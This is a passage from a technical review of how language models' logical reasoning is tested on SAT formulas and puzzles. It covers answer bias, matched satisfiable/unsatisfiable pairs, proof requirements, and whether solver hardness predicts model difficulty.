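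| Disks | Moves | Error rate per move that gives 50% success | Predicted success, from 96% at five disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 96% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 71% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.07% | 26% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.008% | 0.002% |

If Claude's error rate per move were constant, its accuracy would collapse at around 11 or 12 disks, but it was already close to zero at eight. If Claude made its first error by about move 45 in half of its eight-disk attempts, its error rate was about 1.5% per move, more than ten times the rate implied by its five-disk score. So its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

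Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude got through more than 100 moves on ten disks but went wrong before move 50 on 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, because the ten smallest disks have to reach the third peg before the 11th can move. A solver's procedure would therefore make the same opening moves in both cases, but Claude failed at moves it could produce correctly when the prompt mentioned fewer disks. Compounding slips can't explain that unless the size of the puzzle itself makes slips more likely.

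This is fairly good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't apply one procedure consistently at every size, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. The model may have lost track of more disks, or tried to abbreviate a list it expected to be long.

### Does supplying the algorithm help?

Shojaee and colleagues expected that following a given algorithm would be much easier than finding one. When giving the models an algorithm made no difference, they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, not just discovering a strategy.

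Critics pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. If a model already knows the recursive solution, putting it in the prompt adds nothing. The model would then have failed for some reason other than not knowing the method, which fits the evidence about slips.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. But while the pseudocode they supplied for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, the pseudocode for Checker Jumping only has the model try each legal move in turn and back up from dead ends, so the model still has to do the whole search itself. The second test is therefore weaker support than they suggest. A fairer test would supply the fixed pattern of slides and jumps that solves the puzzle at any size.

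### Access to tools

In Apple's study, the models had to write out every move themselves. Khan and colleagues argue that the study therefore tested transcription rather than problem solving, and that the models would have succeeded if they could have run code.

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation organisation METR, makes a similar case in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). According to The Decoder, he thinks a model shows good judgment when it offers a script instead of writing out more than 32,000 moves. He also asks why a discussion of AI should consider the language model apart from the tools that usually come with it.

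Shojaee and colleagues compare the objection that models could solve the puzzles by writing code to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in a mathematics exam when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. Programs that solve these puzzles are also so common that models have probably seen them in training.

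That last point is a strong objection to the 15-disk test, because a model could pass it by recalling a textbook program. In a more interesting example, Khan and colleagues gave two models a Python interpreter and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o chose a plausible rule, used Python to carry it out and returned an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to moving people in pairs, which works. Correcting one's own mistakes is part of solving a puzzle, but this was a single case and Python did the checking.

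The two sides largely measure different things. Tools raise scores on many constraint problems, as they did for all six models on MathConstraint, so it makes sense to allow them when the goal is to solve the puzzle. A test without tools measures whether the model can follow a long procedure by itself without losing track. A model that fails this test has a real weakness, but it may still know exactly how the puzzle works.

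### Later results on the same puzzles

Scores on ZebraLogic rose quickly after the first tests. According to Skaisgiris and colleagues, the top entry on its public leaderboard in June 2026 was still a version of o3-mini from January 2025, with 91.7%. That is more than ten points above o1. With a top entry that old, the leaderboard probably reflects who submits results more than what current models can do.

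Models that use a solver for the deduction do better still. Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic puzzles this way, and 96.5% of those with more than 10¹⁰ possible grids. On ZebraExtreme, the best combination, gpt-oss-20b with a solver, reached 84.75%.

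## Can a model be right without solving the problem?

A model will almost never fill in a large logic grid correctly by guessing. But a satisfiability question has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses can be right half the time. It can do much better if some feature of the formula indicates the answer.

### Shortcuts to a verdict

The simplest shortcut is to always give the more common verdict. A slightly better one, described in the first section, is to guess from the number of clauses. The table shows what each would score on large random 3-SAT formulas.

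| Method | Low density (nearly all satisfiable) | At the transition (half satisfiable) | High density (almost none satisfiable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | about 100% | 50% | about 0% |
| Always answer "unsatisfiable" | about 0% | 50% | about 100% |
| Answer "unsatisfiable" above the transition density | about 100% | 50% | about 100% |

The counting rule in the last row produces an easy-hard-easy curve without any search. Hazra and colleagues found a similar curve when they asked ordinary models for only a yes or no.

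Even if a model must give a satisfying assignment, it can still guess one when there are many solutions. A random assignment satisfies 20 clauses about one time in 14. A 75-variable formula at 3.5 clauses per variable has 262 clauses, and a random assignment satisfies all of them about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Guessing is therefore a concern mainly for short formulas.

### Cues that survive at the transition

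A classifier can score above 50% at the transition without solving the formulas, even though counting clauses doesn't help there. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) showed this in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, all at the density where half are satisfiable. They then trained a classifier on 61 features that a computer can calculate quickly without solving the formula. It correctly predicted whether a formula was satisfiable 68–76% of the time, even for 600-variable formulas that took a conventional solver a median of ten hours.

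Two of the features accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. One measures how unevenly each variable's appearances are split between plain and negated. If most variables appear mainly in one form, setting each variable to make its more common form true satisfies many clauses, so lopsided formulas are more often satisfiable. The other feature comes from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables can take values between 0 and 1. A tiny decision tree using only these two features, and trained only on 100-variable formulas, predicted satisfiability correctly more than 65% of the time at every size.

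Neural networks do better still. Those in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (Cameron, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reached 84% accuracy on 600-variable formulas. One of them passes the formula through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot be carrying out hours of search.

Neither study tested language models, and a language model would struggle to solve the relaxed problem without tools. Counting signs is much easier, and Hazra and colleagues saw ordinary models do something similar. Giving the correct verdict 65–70% of the time at the transition is therefore weak evidence that a model searched.

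### What a model learns from logic examples

Training can teach a model such cues even when it could have learned the correct procedure. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Honghua Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with BERT, a small, early language model. Each problem gives facts and if-then rules, and the model must decide whether a further statement follows from them. They proved that a BERT with n layers can represent a procedure that solves every such problem needing up to n − 2 reasoning steps.

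The researchers then wrote two generators that can produce the same problems but with different frequencies. A BERT trained on the first scored at least 95.5% on new examples from it, however many steps they needed, but only 57.3% on six-step examples from the second. Training on both generators didn't fix this. Accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the second generator.

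One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so "true" becomes more likely as the number of rules grows. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the first generator's examples with 80 rules. Satisfiability has the same property in reverse, since adding a clause can remove solutions but never create them. The number of clauses will therefore be correlated with the verdict unless the generator deliberately prevents it.

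Honghua Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the first generator's data so that, for nearly all examples, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. BERT's score on six-step problems from the second generator rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the amount of data that must be generated grows quickly as more cues are balanced at once. For one typical combination, balancing the number of facts required at least 5.5 times as much data. Adding the average length of the rules raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 56.

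BERT answers in a single pass without writing out intermediate work, so these results don't carry over directly to reasoning models. But they show that a model can get near-perfect scores on problems from one generator and fail on the same kind of problem from another.

### Bias in either direction

A simple check for answer bias is to add a model's accuracy on satisfiable problems to its accuracy on unsatisfiable ones. Suppose a model calls 81% of problems satisfiable regardless of their conditions. It will be right on 81% of the satisfiable problems and 19% of the unsatisfiable ones, for a total of 100%. Only a total above 100% indicates that the model's verdicts depend on the right answer.

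Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turned 2,100 formulas into stories and asked for a verdict on each. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on the hardest group, which had 31–50 conditions:

| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 13.2 | 102.5 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-32B | 43.9 | 58.6 | 102.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5 | 17.9 | 105.4 |
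| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 155.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 156.1 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on these puzzles were unrelated to whether a solution existed. o4-mini did better than Wei and colleagues suggest when they call its 65.0% on unsatisfiable puzzles close to the random baseline of 50%. A guesser that called 91.1% of all puzzles satisfiable, to match o4-mini's accuracy on the satisfiable ones, would get only 8.9% of the unsatisfiable ones right.

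Most of the biased models in these studies lean towards answering "satisfiable". In the 2-SAT test by Es-sebbani and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The opposite bias also occurs, even in newer models. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models declared problems unsolvable more often as the problems grew, whether or not a solution existed. GPT-5.2 largely avoided this on problems of size 10, which it could solve, but showed the same pattern at size 30. When the researchers removed the explicit "no solution" option from the prompt, most models stopped detecting unsolvable problems. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

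### Matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues found a strong bias towards "satisfiable" in their 75-variable experiment. In their second experiment, they tried to remove the help that density gives by using only unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, 70 at each of 13 sizes. A model that counts clauses should wrongly call all of them satisfiable.

As the formulas grew, GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed more accurate than the rest, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely. But a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on this test, and o1 had tended to give that answer in the 75-variable experiment.

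The researchers therefore gave each formula a satisfiable partner. They tried flipping the sign of one variable in one clause, then replacing one variable with another, then deleting a clause, and stopped when a solver confirmed that the result had a solution.

For example, no order satisfied everyone in the nine-guest dinner from the first section, where the ninth guest liked pie and ravioli and disliked burger. If one word changes so that this guest likes burger, an order of burger and soup satisfies all nine.

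The score for such pairs is the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs for which the model gets both verdicts right. Let r_S be the share of satisfiable members it gets right and r_U the share of unsatisfiable members. Then

$$\max(0,\; r_S + r_U - 1) \;\le\; \text{ADR} \;\le\; \min(r_S, r_U).$$

If a model is right on 90% of the satisfiable members and 80% of the unsatisfiable ones, at least 20% and at most 10% + 20% = 30% of the pairs contain an error, so its ADR is between 0.7 and 0.8.

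A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 0.5 and an ADR of 0, because it gets one member of every pair right. The same is true of any rule that depends only on length or density, provided the edit is too small to change its answer. A model that flips a fair coin also has an accuracy of 0.5, but it gets both members right in a quarter of the pairs, so its ADR is 0.25. If the coin lands on "satisfiable" 90% of the time, the ADR is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

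The earlier SATQuest test (2025) also gave credit only when a model judged both members of a pair correctly. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on pairs that differed by one sign.

### How models scored on the pairs

On very small 3-SAT formulas, ADR was close to 1. From 25 variables upwards, most ordinary models had an ADR below 0.2, and every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5. Unbiased random guessing would have produced a higher ADR than those ordinary models achieved, so their low scores partly reflect bias.

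GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 at 25 variables, so its accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90. With 70 pairs, the margin of error on the ADR is about ten percentage points either way.

At 50 variables GPT-5 scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished. The score must leave out the unfinished runs, because if they counted as wrong, no more than 20% of pairs could have had two right answers. If a fifth of the 70 pairs finished, the score is based on about 14 pairs, five of them right. Counting all the unfinished pairs as failures would lower the score to 0.07, and counting them as successes would raise it to 0.87. The runs that finished may also have been unusual, for example because the formulas were easier or because the model gave up early. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 often ran out of time on these formulas, but little evidence of how often it would have been right.

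On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5's ADR stayed high at every size tested, from 10 to 50 variables. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10 because it kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 did better on 2-SAT than on 3-SAT, which fits the idea that it fails on 3-SAT because of the search required. However, 2-SAT formulas can also be much shorter for the same number of variables, which could also explain the difference.

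ADR is always lower than accuracy, which can make it look more revealing than it is. On pairs of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. Two independent answers that are each right 77% of the time will both be right 59% of the time, so requiring both to be right accounts for the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that ordinary measures overstate reasoning.

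### Do the pairs bring cues of their own?

A model can't tell the two formulas in a pair apart by cues they share. Apart from the edit, the formulas have the same length, density and balance of signs, so most of the features that Xu and colleagues used would barely differ between them.

The drawback is that the formulas are unusual. Zhang and colleagues had earlier generated 320 random 75-variable formulas at 3.5 clauses per variable, and all of them were satisfiable, so unsatisfiable ones of that size and density are probably rarer than one in 100. Editing doesn't seem to have narrowed the selection further, because the researchers repaired every formula they had kept.

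Any solution to the repaired formula satisfies all the clauses that the single edit left unchanged. It must also violate the old version of the edited clause, since otherwise the original formula would have had a solution. So the unsatisfiable formula always has an assignment that satisfies every clause but one, and a model that searches properly but checks carelessly could easily accept it. In the satisfiable formula, the three variables of the old clause are frozen, meaning they take the same values in every solution, because every solution must violate that clause. The repaired dinner has only one acceptable order, whereas the original five-guest dinner had six.

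Both formulas in a pair are therefore likely to be harder than a typical formula at the same density. A low ADR shows that a model can't handle near misses, which is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the model relied on cues.

A model trained on pairs could also learn patterns specific to those pairs. Selsam and colleagues built a second set in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions of three to nine clauses, and its partner contained the same clauses with one sign flipped. Their network scored 100%, apparently by memorising the three contradictions. Recognising a known contradiction is a valid way to refute a formula, but the researchers did not expect the network to recognise others. Zhang and colleagues planted no contradictions and did not train the models on their pairs, so this is more a risk for future tests than a flaw in theirs. Counting the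 clauses in each unsatisfiable formula's smallest contradiction would show whether their low-density formulas are unusually easy to refute.

### What a witness adds

Asking for a witness blocks most of these shortcuts on satisfiable problems, because a program can check it against every clause. On the hard set of MathConstraint, Pati and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave the right verdict on 62.9% of problems but fully solved only 8.5%. Stronger models had smaller gaps but still gave correct verdicts without valid solutions. Even with Python and solvers available, GPT-5.5 failed on 63 of the 329 problems, giving an invalid solution in 44 cases and the wrong verdict in only seven.

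In SATBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles satisfiable, but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the assignments from the model's text, and it sometimes missed part of a valid one. When people checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments, 93% were correct, so such errors probably explain only a small part of the gap.

On unsatisfiable puzzles, Claude's score fell only from 66.4% to 61.1% when its explanation also had to be right. Wei and colleagues conclude that explanations are less reliable on satisfiable puzzles, but they applied different standards to the two kinds of puzzle. For a satisfiable puzzle, the model's assignment had to meet every condition. For an unsatisfiable one, GPT-4o was given the true reason and judged whether the model's explanation broadly reflected it.

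### Why unsatisfiable problems remain the weak spot

An unsatisfiable formula has no solution that a model could show, so most tests accept the bare verdict. A model can then be right because it looked for a solution and didn't find one. NeuroSAT, the first network that Selsam and colleagues trained, works this way. Its output is weakly "unsatisfiable" until it finds a solution, and then it switches. On pairs with 40 variables, it correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. By the bounds above, its ADR was between 0.69 and 0.73, although it never proved any formula unsatisfiable. A model can therefore get a high ADR by being good at finding solutions, even if it can't prove that none exists.

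Language models may have a similar gap. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, when models wrongly called a formula satisfiable, their written work contained less search for a contradiction and more checking of particular assignments.

A stricter test would require a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) illustrates one standard format with a two-step proof from the clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y.

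- **Derive x.** If x were false, the first clause would force y to be true, and the second clause would then fail.
- **Derive a contradiction.** Since x is true, the third clause forces y to be true, and the fourth clause then fails.

Each step names the clauses it uses, so a program can check it without any search.

Proofs of unsatisfiability can be long. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that short, quickly checkable proofs exist for every unsatisfiable formula only if unsatisfiability belongs to NP, which is an open question. But length may not be a problem for some test formulas. A solver usually learns one new clause from each conflict, and Verma's dense random formulas with about 60 variables caused a median of 43.5 conflicts, so a proof might take a few dozen steps. SATQuest offers a less demanding alternative by asking for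 a minimal set of the formula's clauses that can't all be true together. A solver can check the set, though a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it.

Models can write checkable proofs in at least some settings. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a simple logical language. On one basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. Models also often wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. This inconsistency would have been hidden if the models had given only a verdict without a proof.

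## Is what is hard for a solver also hard for a language model?

Most tests of this kind rank problems by a measure taken from solvers or complexity theory, such as clause density, conflict count or the number of possible assignments, and plot a model's accuracy against it. Hazra and colleagues, for example, describe their experiment as varying the "inherent hardness" of the formulas. The assumption is that a model is more likely to fail on problems that take a solver more work.

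It would be reasonable to expect the same problems to be hard for a model that worked like a solver. It would write out its guesses and contradictions, and each extra contradiction would be another chance to make a mistake. Language models can work this way in principle. Verma cites a 2025 result by Pan and colleagues that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can decide 3-SAT by writing out a backtracking search. Some measures of difficulty also seem to carry over in practice. Es-sebbani and colleagues observe that the depth of inference a problem requires often predicts how hard it is for models. But the problems that are hard for a solver need not be hard for a model that reaches its answers another way.

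### Why random formulas cannot test the assumption

If a model's accuracy on random formulas dips near the phase transition, the model may be searching, which takes longest there, or it may be judging by the number of clauses, which is least informative there. Both explanations predict the dip, because the density of a random formula determines how much work a solver typically does and how reliable the clause count is.

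Making the formulas larger doesn't separate the two explanations either, since it lengthens both the text and the search. The same problem affects logic grids. Lin and colleagues found that most models struggled on puzzles where the solver Z3 ran into more than 20 conflicts, but larger grids also tend to cause more conflicts. A better test would use formulas that look similar but take a solver very different amounts of work.

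### Ladders and expanders

In July 2026, Verma tested this with unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas, the puzzles about guests who report odd or even numbers of handshakes. Formulas built on ladder graphs have short resolution proofs, while those built on expander graphs require exponentially long ones.

The two kinds of formula have similar densities because of how a report turns into clauses. Three possible handshakes can happen or not happen in eight combinations. A report of "odd" or "even" rules out four of them, and each takes one clause. In an expander where all V guests have three possible handshakes, there are 4V clauses and 1.5V variables (each handshake involves two guests), so the density is

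$$\alpha = \frac{4V}{1.5V} \approx 2.67.$$

The four guests at the corners of a ladder have only two possible handshakes each, and they contribute two clauses each. With 12 guests, the expander has 48 clauses and 18 variables, or about 2.67 clauses per variable, while the ladder has 40 clauses and 16 variables, or 2.5 clauses per variable. These ratios get closer as the formulas grow. The longest clauses in both formulas have three variables.

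At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had 51 times as many conflicts on the expanders as on the ladders, on average. If solver hardness carried over to language models, the models should do better on the ladders.

Verma tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, none of which is a reasoning model. Each received the same 243 formulas of roughly 12 to 30 variables: 60 expanders, 60 ladders, 60 random unsatisfiable formulas at a density of about 6, 60 random satisfiable ones at about 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. The formulas were in the bare format that solvers read, and the models had to say whether each was satisfiable. A reply without a readable answer counted as wrong.

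The assumption would pass only if two or more of the three models scored at least 20 points higher on ladders, by a statistically clear margin. Correctness also had to fall as the solver's conflicts rose. Verma recorded these criteria but acknowledges being unable to show that they came before the results.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the solver's median conflicts for comparison.

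| Formulas | Solver conflicts at about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Expander | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 157, at 30 variables | 100 | 33 | 100 |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladders than on expanders, and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, though Mistral's gap could be chance (p = 0.06). Llama 4 did 32 points worse on ladders, which is very unlikely to be chance. Pooling all three models gives a gap of 1.7 points in the predicted direction. A gap at least that large would occur 74% of the time if there were no real difference.

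Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the correlation between correctness and solver conflicts was +0.15, so the models were, if anything, right slightly more often on formulas that caused the solver more conflicts. Llama 3.3's gap was large enough to meet that part of the criteria, but its correctness was almost unrelated to conflicts (+0.03), and no model passed overall.

The pooled gap of 1.7 points is the average of large effects in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that the graph made no difference. Llama 4 evidently responded to something that distinguishes ladders from expanders, but it did better on the kind of graph that is harder for a solver.

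### Were these models searching at all?

Every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the share it called unsatisfiable. Results on the random formulas suggest that these verdicts had little to do with search. Llama 4 called practically every random formula satisfiable, whether or not it was. Llama 3.3 scored 92% on the satisfiable ones and 27% on the unsatisfiable ones. These scores add up to 119%, compared with 100% for a model that ignored the conditions. Llama 3.3's answers on expanders were typically about 550 tokens long, which would leave about five tokens for each of the 113 conflicts that a solver meets at 24 variables.

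The models weren't following the clause-counting rule either. At six clauses per variable, that rule would have labelled every random unsatisfiable formula correctly, yet all three models did worst or nearly worst on them. Two models got all three pigeonhole formulas right, although these were among the hardest for the solver. Llama 3.3 may have recognised their standard layout, since its accuracy on pigeonhole formulas fell sharply when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses.

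Verma counted a model as uninformative if it got almost none of the random satisfiable formulas right, because it would then be answering "unsatisfiable" to everything. There was no matching rule for a model that tended to answer "satisfiable", as Llama 4 did on random formulas. The experiment is good evidence that solver effort doesn't predict the verdicts of models that mostly guess, but it provides little evidence about a model that carries out a search.

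The results leave open the case of a reasoning model, which would be the natural candidate. Verma tested a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but excluded it from the main analysis because it gave no readable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas. Including it moves the pooled gap only to 2.5 points. Verma also gave the formulas to a reasoning model from Nvidia, mainly to measure how many tokens it used.

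Problem size also limits the comparison. At about 60 variables, the solver had 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, but Verma expected the models' accuracy at that size to be too low to compare. At 12 to 24 variables, the solver had only 3.3 to 3.6 times as many conflicts on expanders.

Even so, a difference of that size could have been noticeable. A model that searched as Glucose does, with a 1% chance of ruining its answer at each conflict, would solve 72% of the ladders (0.99³³) but only 32% of the expanders (0.99¹¹³) at about 24 variables. With a 0.1% chance, the gap would shrink to about seven points, but the model would score around 90% or better on both, and none of the three models came close to that. The small formulas therefore weaken the test but don't make it useless, because a model that searched like a solver and was as inaccurate as these three should probably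 have shown a clear gap in favour of ladders.

The choice of graph also affects more than the length of the proof. At the sizes tested, about 20% of a ladder's clauses are two-variable clauses from its corners, while expanders have none. A model could respond to those shorter clauses, or to some other visible feature of the graph, without doing any of the work that a proof requires.

### Families with equal clause counts

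In *Beyond Clause Count*, a preliminary study for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Jiang and Cai (2026) reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite of Verma's. They argue that the usual settings, such as the numbers of clauses and variables, don't capture how hard it is to refute an unsatisfiable formula. They propose proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, as a better guide.

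Jiang and Cai gave models Tseitin formulas built on different kinds of graph, with chains of implications and random 3-SAT formulas as controls. The Tseitin families differed substantially in difficulty even though they had the same number of clauses. The models were also often strongly biased towards one of the two verdicts, which overall accuracy did not show.

Equal clause counts leave a lot free to vary. A guest with d possible handshakes needs 2^(d−1) clauses of d variables each, so the same number of clauses can encode quite different parties:

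| Party | Clauses | Variables | Variables per clause | Total entries to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 guests, three possible handshakes each | 48 | 18 | 3 | 144 |
| 6 guests, four possible handshakes each | 48 | 12 | 4 | 192 |

Verma points out that variable counts, input lengths and clause widths varied between Jiang and Cai's problem families. The differences in accuracy could come from any of these, from the lengths of the proofs, or from the models' bias.

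The two studies are compatible because families can differ in difficulty for a model without ranking in the same order as they do for a solver. Verma's data contain such differences, including a 32-point gap between Llama 4's scores on ladders and expanders. Jiang and Cai found that clause count leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. Verma found that solver conflicts don't explain the rest, at least in three models that gave only a verdict. Jiang and Cai left comparing individual formulas with solver effort to future work, and Verma did roughly that.

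### Newer models writing proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou give better evidence that problems that are hard for solvers are also hard for language models, because they tested stronger models and required proofs. One of their tasks has 300 problems from eight families. A model must write a proof in which each inference uses at most five statements it already has, and a program checks every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 72%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 53%. GPT-5 scored 37%.

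The leading models did well on graph colouring and on problems that follow a chain of dependencies. They did much worse on Tseitin formulas, a variant of the pigeonhole problem, and subset-cardinality formulas. No model reached 40% on the last of these, in which one set of conditions requires at least half of certain variables to be true and another allows at most half. Problem size doesn't explain the ranking, because some of the easier families had larger problems.

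Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that solvers and language models share a weakness on Tseitin formulas. Each condition in such a formula can be satisfied on its own, and any small group of them can be satisfied together. The contradiction appears only when all the conditions are added up. Resolution does this very inefficiently, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that current models also do it poorly.

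This partly supports the assumption, and the models were clearly doing more than guessing. But it compares whole families, which differ in many ways, and doesn't compare Tseitin formulas that have short proofs with ones that have long proofs. The individual problems also weren't especially hard for a solver. Arkoudas and Batzoglou made sure that each had a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, and most had one of fewer than 150. The exponentially long proofs that large Tseitin formulas are known for therefore can't explain the models' trouble with these families.

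Which problems were hard also varied by model. On problems about pyramids of dependent tasks, OpenAI's o3 solved essentially all of them and Grok-4 solved 60%, even though Grok-4's overall score was more than twice as high (48% against 22%). If difficulty depended only on the problem, the stronger model should not have done so much worse on an easy family.

A more direct test would give models like these matched ladders and expanders and require a proof for each.

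### One formula, several methods

Tseitin formulas are hard for resolution but easy for anyone who knows what they encode. According to *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), the formula is satisfiable if and only if the number of guests who reported "odd" is even. An expander with 60 variables has 40 guests, so counting these reports takes seconds, while Glucose typically runs into thousands of conflicts. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) adds that some other proof systems refute Tseitin formulas easily, whatever the graph.

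The reports are easy to recover from the clauses too. For a guest with handshakes x, y and z, the report "odd" rules out the case where none of them happened, which gives the clause x ∨ y ∨ z. It also rules out the three cases where exactly two happened, and each of those gives a clause with two negations. A report of "even" gives clauses with one or three negations. A reader who noticed this could check whether one clause per guest has an odd or even number of negations, and then decide whether the formula is satisfiable without any search.

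Three methods would therefore rank the same formulas quite differently:

| Formula | Backtracking solver | Adding up the reports | Judging by clause density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin, expander | slow, and exponentially worse with size | one pass | wrong |
| Tseitin, ladder | fast | one pass | wrong |
| Random unsatisfiable, density 6 | fast at the sizes tested | does not apply | right |

Models sometimes find such a way around the search. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models graph-colouring problems as abstract formulas, with variable names like A13 and A14 and no mention of graphs or colours. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised more than a dozen of the 70 problems as graph colouring. In one, it found four points that were all linked to one another and built its proof on the fact that three colours could not be enough for them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that this draws on knowledge from training,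 but they regard it as insight rather than a loophole. For a model that works this way, a problem's difficulty depends partly on how recognisable its structure is, which a conflict count doesn't measure.

Familiarity may matter outside logic formulas as well. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it explains why models failed on short River Crossing puzzles but solved much longer Tower of Hanoi ones. River Crossing offers more choices at each move, but they point out that its 11-move puzzle has a far smaller search space than the 255-move Tower of Hanoi where models began to fail. They can't tell from computational complexity alone which puzzle is harder for a model, so they use size mostly to track how a model does as one type of puzzle grows, rather than to compare different types.

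Verma concludes that classical hardness is "a property of an instance–solver pair". If a model's accuracy stays flat or improves as the number of conflicts rises, the model may not be working through the conditions at all, or it may be working through them by a method whose difficulty isn't measured by conflicts.

A tester can learn more from such a curve by deciding in advance which method to look for and what would make it fail. A model that backtracks should make more errors as conflicts rise. A model that adds up the handshake reports should make more errors as the number of guests rises, and should do about equally well on ladders and expanders of the same size. A model that judges by density should call both kinds satisfiable, regardless of how long their proofs are.

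## Does accuracy survive changes that leave the problem the same?

A tester who gives a model the same problem in two forms can learn something about the model without first guessing its method. If she renames a formula's variables and shuffles its clauses, any assignment that satisfied the original still satisfies the new version under the new names. Proofs carry over too, because the renamed clauses merge just as the originals did. Verma uses this argument to prove that the shortest resolution refutation keeps the same length. A method that uses only the formula's constraints should therefore do about equally well on both versions. In the matched-pair test, by contrast, a small edit changes the answer.

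Other changes preserve less:

| Change | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables, reordering clauses | solutions and shortest proof | layout of the text |
| Retelling as a story | solutions and shortest proof, if the story is faithful | length of the text and effort of reading it |
| Adding unrelated clauses that are easy to satisfy | the verdict | number of variables and length of the text |
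| Translating into another type of problem | the verdict | size of the problem and length of its proofs |

A model can be reasoning even if its accuracy changes somewhat after a pure renaming. A solver that breaks ties by taking the first variable on the list will search in a different order after a shuffle and may take more or fewer steps, but its answer stays the same because it makes no mistakes. A model that followed the same procedure with occasional mistakes would get some versions right and others wrong. Shuffling can also make mistakes more likely by separating related clauses.

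When a problem is written as a story, models also misread some clauses, and these errors accumulate over many clauses like any others. A moderate drop in accuracy on a longer or wordier version is therefore weak evidence against reasoning. A very large drop between two texts of the same length and format is harder to explain by accumulated errors.

### Pigeonholes in a different order

Verma found such a drop using five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes and always one more pigeon than holes. Each formula appeared once in its standard layout and 15 times with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled, giving five standard prompts and 75 altered ones. All of them were unsatisfiable.

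Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only five of the 75 altered ones (6.7%). Its accuracy fell by at least 86.7 percentage points on every formula. Llama 4's accuracy barely changed, going from zero to 6.7%, because it got almost every version wrong. All its correct answers were on the smallest formula.

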